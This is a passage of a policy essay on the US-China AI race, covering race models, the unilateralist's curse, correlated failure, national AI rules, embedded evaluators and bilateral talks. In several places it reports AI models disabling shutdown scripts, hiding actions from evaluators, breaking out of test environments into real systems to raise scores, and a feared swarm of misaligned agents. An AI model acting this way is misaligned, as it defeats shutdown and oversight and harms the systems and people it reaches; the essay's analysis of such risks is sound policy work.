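Abiri thinks that the race persists as an argument because it is useful to companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and to politicians, who prefer simple stories. OpenAI named the Chinese Communist Party in its letter to the government but named nobody in its safety framework, which fits this suspicion. So does the breadth of the proposed ban on state laws, since a race among the few companies that build frontier models doesn't require ten years without state regulation of AI in general.

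The people involved may still be sincere. China is a capable competitor, and a company can fear it while also benefiting from the lighter regulation that the fear produces. Dropping a safety rule has the same effect on safety whatever the motive, but the motive matters a great deal for what might persuade Congress to restore the rule. If officials truly fear falling behind, a credible Chinese commitment to take similar precautions should make them more willing to regulate. If they are only using China as an excuse, an agreement with Beijing would change little because they would soon find another excuse.

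### Can a lead pay for caution?

The model supports the argument that staying ahead of China lets the leader take more precautions without being overtaken. At full enmity, raising the lead, d, from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 percent to 40 percent. People who favor strict controls on chip exports can therefore present them as a safety measure.

Anthropic's policy contains a version of this idea. If the company develops a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi similarly argued that Anthropic could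 now hold back its own next large models until a rival caught up.

The time a company has for caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival. An American company six months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another American company has only two weeks. Export controls don't widen its lead over the other American company, and Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that no competitor anywhere was close.

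Efforts to extend a lead can also increase enmity. If a new round of controls doubled the lead but also doubled how much each side minded the other winning, the ratio of lead to enmity (d/e) would stay the same and the leader would be no safer. Nobody can measure enmity between countries well enough to say whether this has happened. A lead also only allows a company or government to be more careful without falling behind, and it can just as easily use the lead to go faster.

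## Whether two leading blocs are more dangerous than many

Two leading AI blocs are not necessarily more dangerous than one or ten. Each additional developer adds pressure to hurry and another chance that somebody is reckless. But when there are only a few developers, more people rely on each one, so a single mistake affects more of them at once.

### Racing against more competitors

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader at full enmity can set its safety level only as high as its lead over the runner-up. The number of teams affects how close the runner-up is. Suppose each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1. The capabilities of n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1), and the lead is the gap between the top two. The average safety level is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the average risk of disaster is n/(n + 1). The general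 formula in the paper gives the same result and also covers lower enmity.

| Teams | Average lead | Risk at full enmity | Risk at enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no rival | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 77% |

A team with no rival has no reason to skip precautions. When teams are as hostile to each other as possible, adding a second team creates most of the danger, and later teams add little. When the teams mind losing less, going from two to five adds more danger than it would between fully hostile teams.

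Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. AI companies publish their benchmark scores, so the exception probably doesn't apply to them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies racing from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. Two companies spend 11 percent of their compute this way and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three companies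 spend 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance. Four or five companies spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance.

The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan tuned the model to reproduce it with three companies, so only the differences between the cases are informative. These differences arise because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which is half with two companies and a fifth with five. Each additional company also gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. A rule binding every company to the pace that is best for them as a group would cut the risk to 6 percent. In this model, such a rule affects the risk far more than whether there are two companies or five.

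In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which competing firms share a fixed stock of resources, and likewise find that more firms make the race faster and less safe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer, because firms can spend some of them on safety. A government that wants to limit computing power for safety would need to know which side of the critical number the industry is on, but nobody has measured this.

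### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can also release something dangerous without pressure from competitors, because it misjudges the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates, with some random error, whether a step such as publishing a risky discovery would do more good than harm. The step goes ahead if even one actor decides in favor, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The more actors there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

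If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each actor has a 10 percent chance of making a reckless release, the probability of at least one such release is 19 percent with two actors, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten.

Treating developers' mistakes as independent is a strong assumption. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so when one misses a danger, others often will too. If they all always made the same mistake, ten developers would be no more likely to cause a reckless release than one. The true chance for ten is probably between 10 and 65 percent.

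Actors can also correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence when many others could have acted and didn't, or by agreeing to vote, which is easier for two than for ten. National law also helps by replacing several companies' decisions with one. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, this only moves the problem to the level of nations, where the country with the most favorable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. If each government had a 10 percent chance of wrongly allowing a release, the chance that at least one did would be 19 percent with two governments and 88 percent with twenty.

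More actors also make it more likely that somebody takes a beneficial step. Hugging Face, for example, gained from having another supplier when it turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. Bostrom and colleagues concede that progress has often come from people who defied their peers, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. This argument for more actors seems weaker for the most dangerous models, because a developer can't undo the publication of weights but can still publish them later if it was wrong to hold back.

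### Reaching an agreement

Economists have long argued that small groups can more easily provide something that benefits all their members. Suppose a safety research program costs $30 million and would spare the leading AI powers $100 million in losses, divided evenly. With two powers, each saves $50 million, so either would pay for the whole program alone. With ten, each saves $10 million, so none would pay for it alone, although all ten would gain by splitting the bill. Two powers also have only one relationship to manage, while ten have 45.

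The curse works in reverse when every party has to consent, because any one of them can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. If each party had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, a good agreement would fail 19 percent of the time with two parties and 65 percent of the time with ten.

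Large groups do sometimes cooperate. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended one kind of genetic research until they agreed on safety guidelines the next year. A larger group also has more members who might be willing to take on the burden.

The argument works less well for rivals, since neither wants to slow down alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms. When neither is ahead, both can pause as long as their AI is only slightly more capable than they know how to make safe, but they race once it is much more capable than that. This suggests that two rivals can restrain themselves but may have to do so early.

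A small group can also settle for a weak agreement. In September 2026, five American frontier developers and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and independent audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects it won't slow the race.

### When many users fail together

Correlated failure happens when many systems fail together because they share one source. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI model that has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. The number of suppliers doesn't change the average number of hospitals that will have trouble, which is five, but it does affect how often many hospitals have trouble at once.

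| Suppliers, with equal shares | Average failures | Chance that at least half fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.006% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With two suppliers, at least half the hospitals fail if either model is flawed, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The same average number of failures can do much more harm when they happen together, because the other 95 hospitals can take the patients if five fail, but patients may have nowhere to go if fifty fail on the same day.

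Researchers often call this situation monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing it for algorithms in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off, because all of them then make the same mistakes. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses British financial regulation, argues that a single firm can't see how much its whole sector depends on a few models, or fix that dependence with its own controls.

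Buying from several vendors may not help either. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that insurers remain exposed to the same errors if their vendors all build on one underlying model. Because Qwen is so popular, a company could buy two products with different names that are both adaptations of it. But when the developer fixes a shared model, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

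*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, lists some reasons to think the danger is smaller than it looks. Model providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider, and frequent updates give a hidden flaw less time to spread. The backups would help most if one provider had an outage, and less if the rival's model had the same weakness.

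There is some evidence that rival models share weaknesses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the mistakes of AI agents on 50 questions. The correlation between agents' errors was 0.68 when they ran the same model and 0.40 when they ran different ones, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten agents running the same model are therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten running different models to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of different models would be equivalent to only about 2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, among older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

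These numbers need some care because whether models agree "too much" depends on what one would expect from independent models, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows. Some questions are so hard that any forecaster would tend to get them wrong. Forecasting errors are also a poor guide to weak safeguards, on which suppliers differ a lot, as the American government's hijacking tests showed. Additional suppliers therefore probably help less than the table suggests, especially against weaknesses from shared data and methods. They should help more against weaknesses from one company's choices.

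### Scrutiny and dependence

When few organizations can build a frontier model, few people outside them know enough to check their work. A regulator in another country can test a finished model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to see how the company trained it or uses it internally. Two blocs are clearly better than one, because each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes. The American tests of Chinese models weren't neutral, but they gave users everywhere information that the developers hadn't published.

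Third countries are also in a weaker position when they have few suppliers. A country with ten good options can drop a supplier that lowers its standards, but with two blocs it has only one alternative, which may be less safe or politically unacceptable. When the United States briefly banned overseas access to Fable 5, every foreign customer lost the same model at once. This was a correlated failure caused by a government order rather than a technical flaw.

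An agreement is easier to reach between two blocs than among many, but it leaves out most countries. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose that a club of advanced states control the key ingredients of AI, and Hatz notes that such clubs risk deepening the divide between members and everyone else. Critics have long said the same about nuclear arrangements.

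### Would one dominant country be safest?

The race model suggests that one leader would be safer than two. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead. He argued that a healthy lead would give the country time to work on the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt almost every step of this plan.

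One of their worries is preventive war, in which a state attacks before a rival's growing advantage becomes decisive. They give several reasons to think China wouldn't attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the American program, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might do so again if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The danger therefore seems low now, but it would be greatest just as Aschenbrenner's plan began to work.

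If the plan worked, nobody outside the United States could restrain whoever controlled the technology. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They add that the Trump administration might not use its lead to improve safety, because it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. It would hardly matter which country had built the AI if it escaped control.

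Nuclear history casts doubt on the diplomatic step too. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control in the Baruch Plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only later, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous in a technology race, according to another work in the review. Equality may therefore make a race more dangerous while making an agreement easier to reach.

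It is also unclear how long a single leader would remain the only one. Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and another study in the review argues that ideas about advanced AI would leak at a similar rate.

A single leading country can also have several competing developers. In Gan's model, four or five companies race at the maximum speed even without a foreign competitor. The best argument for one dominant country is that its government could bind all of those companies by law without anyone else's consent. That would be a large advantage, but only if the government used it, and the United States has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments.

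### Which actors to count

The US and Chinese governments are the most important actors in making a law or treaty, but the most important actors in a race are the developers close enough to the front to win it, most of which are American. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race with two players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players.

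The risk of a reckless release depends on how many actors can publish a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute graded nine leading companies, and if each had an independent 10 percent chance of a reckless release, the chance of at least one would be 61 percent. That is much closer to the figure for ten actors than to the figure for two. Having only two leading countries protects against the curse only if their governments control what their companies release. A 2020 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward AI with general human-level abilities, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have competed at the frontier, but about that many might try if the cost of building a frontier model fell.

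Open weights further increase the number of people whose carelessness matters. Anyone with a copy can publish an altered version, so one careless person among thousands is enough to make a dangerous version available. But only a capable developer can produce the original model, so having fewer such developers should mean fewer dangerous releases.

Openness might also slow the race. In Gan's model, companies that all published their discoveries immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and publishing a model's weights reveals much less than publishing every discovery behind it. The catastrophe in Gan's model is also a loss of control, so the model leaves out criminals who misuse what the companies publish.

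Concentration lowers the risks from haste and from the most reckless actor, and it makes an agreement easier to reach. It also raises the risks of simultaneous failure, unchecked power and dependence on foreign suppliers. Fewer developers are probably safer where one mistake could harm everyone, as with a model that helps build biological weapons. More suppliers are better for everyday uses such as hospital software, provided their models really are different. A country could have many companies offering ordinary models and only a few, under strict rules, building the most dangerous ones.

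## What the United States and China agree and disagree on about safe AI

The fourth premise, missing consensus, would be false if the United States and China agreed on what safe AI requires. They sometimes sound as if they do, but two governments can endorse the same statement and permit very different conduct. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control," according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The American companies that build frontier models say they want the same thing.

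### Degrees of agreement

Agreement on safe AI comes in degrees, from shared words to shared law.

| Degree | What both sides accept | The United States and China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | General aims, such as human control of AI | Reached |
| Same dangers | A list of harms to prevent | Largely reached |
| Same thresholds | The point at which a model needs extra precautions | Not reached |
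| Same tests | A way to find out whether a model has passed that point | Not reached |
| Enforceable rules | Duties, with consequences for breaking them | Not reached |

A threshold is of little use unless both governments use the same test. Suppose they agreed to restrict any model that can carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. Kimi K3 completed no attack in ExploitBench but completed one on the simulated company network. A government that relied on ExploitBench would therefore not restrict the model, while one that relied on the simulated network might.

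The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It set no thresholds, tests or duties, but it did have some influence in China. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the presence of leading Chinese figures at the summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. It represents China abroad but doesn't test models itself.

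Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed red lines that no AI should cross. Nuwa Safety's *Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery* lists them as self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks, help with weapons, and deceiving the people who check for any of these.

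The two countries' official lists of AI dangers moved closer together in September 2026. TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which describes models that disabled shutdown scripts and hid what they had done from evaluators. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. This closely resembles OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company. The framework adds that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. Two weeks later, the American companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to ensure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports.

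Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them (interview carried by CNA in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). In 2025, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two officials could agree on the list of risks and still disagree about whether a six-month delay was justified, if one held CAICT's view and the other held Amodei's.

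### What China requires

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says some services need a security assessment and a filing with regulators before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

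These duties apply only to public services, which leaves gaps. Zhao says that merely publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing such a service. A model that only its developer's staff use does not serve the public, so the Interim Measures would probably not have covered the tests that led to OpenAI's break-in if a Chinese company had run them.

TC260's framework covers such cases and recommends that developers check safety during training. It is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

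China's binding rules are also expanding. Since April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies have had to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Of the binding rules, this comes closest to imposing a duty during development, but a company's own committee may do the review. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Tse says it would be the world's first, in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A general AI law is further off. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed one, but two articles in state media argued in April that it was too early or unwise.

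### What the United States requires

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, focuses on hacking. It requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't give the government power to require licenses, and it sets up no tests for biological weapons risks or for models that deceive their evaluators.

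Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that this voluntary framework has mandatory implications. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, issued the same month, supports that view. The department used export controls to suspend Fable 5, showing that it could stop a release without a licensing law. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for early access will remember this. Compliance Week concludes that both governments now control the moment of release. But a Chinese company can look up what it must file, while an American one faces a classified threshold and an emergency power, both hard to predict.

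Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills before it by early December 2026. One bipartisan draft would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). For now, some of the clearest binding duties are in state laws. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva security policy center GCSP, California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," including stolen weights and loss of control, and New York gives developers about 72 hours to file a report.

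The White House Accord is more demanding of its signatories than the executive order is. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the results. But the companies have no common auditor or test method, so two of them could pass very different audits.

China therefore has stricter national rules on paper, mostly for services that the public uses. Neither country has a binding national rule that would let an independent outsider notice problems while a company is still training and testing a model.

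### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Amodei's proposal addresses this gap by having each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic adopted the idea without waiting for its competitors, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the evaluators had started work.

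| | Chinese inspection | American early access | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Regulators | Federal agencies | An independent outside team |
| When | Before and after public launch | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Throughout development |
| What they examine | Training data, algorithms, the service | The model, mainly its hacking skills | Training, operations, safeguards |
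| Compulsory? | Yes, for public services | No | No |

The Hugging Face break-in is the best argument for the proposal. A regulator who sees a model only before its release would have come too late. An evaluator with access to internal reports and staff might have connected the warning signs in May with the outage in July. A few evaluators' salaries are a tiny expense for a frontier developer.

The banking precedent is less reassuring than it sounds, because supervisors worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Evaluators may come to share the outlook of the people they work with, or soften a report to keep their access. They could also leak a company's secrets. Amodei describes evaluators who check and report, so someone else needs the authority to act on the problems they report. His November essay therefore proposes a law combining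 embedded evaluators with compulsory risk assessments, audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

China hasn't proposed anything similar, although its standards let developers commission assessments from third parties. Its public objections have been to other parts of the plan, not to the evaluators. Amodei also wants to block chip sales to China and restrict distillation, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. An editorial in the state-run China Daily compared the coordination proposed by American AI executives to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh both the competitive effects and the safety benefits of any such plan. A Chinese official could support evaluators inside DeepSeek and still reject a plan that keeps DeepSeek short of chips.

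The two sides disagree on whether export controls make AI safer. Amodei's plan relies on them, while TC260 lists them as a safety risk because cutting off chips and software can disrupt the systems that depend on them.

### Is a shared threshold forming?

The GCSP piece argues that a rough consensus is forming that models trained with about 10^26 operations or more need special scrutiny. An operation is a single arithmetical step, such as a multiplication, and about 30,000 H100 chips would need roughly three months to perform 10^26 of them. The piece cites South Korea's AI law, TC260's framework and the Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress.

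Some governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25. But the American federal bill is only a draft, and the June executive order relies on hacking tests instead.

The Chinese part of the claim is the weakest, and the piece doesn't identify a clause that supports it. An earlier version of the framework proposed registering systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2025 version as still "exploring" ways to grade risk. The 2026 version grades systems by where people use them, how intelligent they are and how widely they are used, not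 by the number of training operations. TC260 is also taking comments until September 2027 on a draft standard for grading AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026). It is therefore too early to say that China and the United States share a threshold.

A threshold based on compute would also treat the two countries unequally. If an American company trained a model with 10^27 operations and a Chinese company used a sixteenth as much compute, or about 6 × 10^25 operations, the Chinese model would fall below the threshold even if it were only six months behind in ability. The GCSP piece recommends combining compute with demonstrated capabilities. That would help, but the two governments would have to agree on how to measure capabilities.

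American and Chinese testers at least study many of the same risks. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. A paper by other Chinese researchers, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested whether agents try to escape and copy themselves. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, has suggested that countries explore recognizing one another's results. The NSA's tests are unsuitable for this because they are classified. The joint British and American study of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can run the same tests, but Britain and the United States are close allies.

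### Where safety ends and ethics begins

Safety, in the narrow sense, means preventing outcomes that nearly everyone would consider disasters, such as an engineered epidemic. Ethics also covers what people should use AI for and whose interests it should serve, including speech, surveillance, privacy and individual rights. The two governments disagree much more about these ethical questions than about safety, and their testers often mix the two.

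When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, it measured skills such as hacking and mathematics, but also how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which was about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI treats a higher score as a sign of censorship. Some of the same answers could help a model comply with China's Interim Measures, which require generated content to uphold "core socialist values." Singer and colleagues report that Chinese testers also mix political checks with others, looking for output that harms China's national image as well as advice on making dangerous chemicals. An overall "safety score" from either country would therefore be of little use to the other.

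China and the United States each protect privacy and rights in some ways but not others. China has had a national law on personal information since 2021, while the United States has no equally broad federal law. But the Chinese law restrains companies far more than it restrains the security services, and citizens have no independent court in which to challenge the state. Americans can challenge their government in independent courts, although foreigners abroad get much weaker protection from American surveillance. Some Chinese scholars want more limits on the state. One proposal, a draft law from Nanjing University, would give rights to people affected by AI and limit how the government uses it.

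### Do shared rules need shared values?

Two ideas from political and legal philosophy help to clarify what the United States and China agree on. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles for different reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side would abandon if it became strong enough. In a 1995 article, Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same result without agreeing on the theory behind it, as judges often do. Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy and Sunstein mostly about courts, so neither idea transfers perfectly to rival states.

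If a person asked a model how to make a virus spread more easily, American and Chinese officials would both want it to refuse, though the American might object because of the right to life and the Chinese official because of social stability. They could write a rule without discussing their reasons. Unlike a truce, the rule could survive a change in the balance of power, because an epidemic would hurt both countries however strong they were. The officials might still argue about how many honest biologists the rule should inconvenience to reduce the risk, but Americans argue about that with one another too. GLM-5.2's greater tendency to answer sensitive biology questions probably reflects weaker precautions rather than a Chinese belief that people should have such help.

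The United States and China would disagree about whether police may use a tool that identifies everyone at a protest from street cameras. The Nanjing draft would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance," and an American official could sign the same words, but each government decides what is lawful. They would therefore agree on the principle and disagree about the protest, whereas Sunstein's judges agree on the case and leave the principle open. The governments could still agree that such a tool must not leak its footage or be easy to hijack. Those would be real safety improvements, but they might also make repression more efficient, and the protesters would have good reason to object to calling the result "safe AI."

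A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square satisfies a Chinese regulator but fails an American test. No rule on political speech could please both governments, but an agreement to prevent catastrophes doesn't need one and could leave the subject out. Some overlap would remain, because both governments worry about models that deceive people. A model that has learned to deny knowing about a famous event, rather than openly declining to discuss it, is deceiving people and could learn to be less honest about other things too. A joint test for deception would have to avoid questions about such events, or the two governments would grade the same answer in opposite ways.

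The United States and China disagree about which humans "human control" of AI should mean. Both governments fear an AI that nobody controls, but each also fears one that the other fully controls. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and Amodei has said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both countries also hack foreign networks, so a shared rule on cyberattacks would probably cover criminals and runaway agents but not their own spies. The GCSP piece includes mass persuasion among four risks that "nobody disputes," which is too optimistic, since governments may disagree about whether something is manipulation or journalism.

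The United States and China can agree on safety rules without sharing values if the rules address an outcome that would hurt both countries and that can be described without terms each would define for itself, such as "lawful" or "harmful content." Pathogens and escaped AI agents meet these conditions, but surveillance and political speech don't.

### Would two countries impose their values on everyone else?

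Only about a fifth of the world's people live in the United States or China, so an agreement between them could look like an imposition on the rest. China's foreign ministry has similarly said that no country or company can find effective solutions alone and that AI governance needs a broad consensus, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

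The objection is weak against a rule on pathogens. The other governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged the same danger for their own reasons, and a country that builds no frontier models would gain protection while giving up little. The two powers also spread their values already, and a narrow safety agreement would add little to that influence. Someone in Kenya, for example, can download Qwen, which is shaped by Beijing's content rules, or use ChatGPT, which is shaped by the choices of a company in San Francisco.

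If the United States and China recognized each other's safety certificates as a whole, and a Chinese certificate covered political content, other countries that relied on the certificates would import a censorship test along with a test for biological weapons. Zhou's idea of mutual recognition would work better if governments recognized each test separately, so that a result on pathogens could count everywhere and a result on national image could count only in China.

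Narrow rules can also burden some countries more than others. A broad ban on publishing model weights would probably hurt poorer countries most. AI Safety in China reports that Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, propose sorting open models by capability and by how far they could spread. Limits on only the most dangerous models would fall mostly on American and Chinese developers. A rule about who may train large models would be much harder to defend because it would protect the two leading countries from new competitors. An Indian or French developer could then make the same complaint about a club that China Daily made about the Americans.

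## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and how such agreements would work

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, but not to limit what their companies may build. The evidence on the fifth premise, that an agreement between them could stop or slow the spread of careless practices, therefore comes mostly from the record of the talks and from older agreements between rivals.

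### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, which produced no joint statement, project or rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes delegations with different purposes. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated AI as a security problem and complained about its misuse, including by China. China sent mainly diplomats responsible for North America, who saw the talks partly as a way to steady the relationship and objected to American limits on chip sales.

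That November, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement. This principle is probably still the most specific limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

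Official talks on AI risks then lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterward that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors," such as criminals and terrorists, and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The dialogue began after about four months.

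The first session was part of trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After one meeting, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported.

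Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit that week, and each government published its own text. Both texts, compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026," while China's says "in November 2026." The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's text still calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported in *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*.

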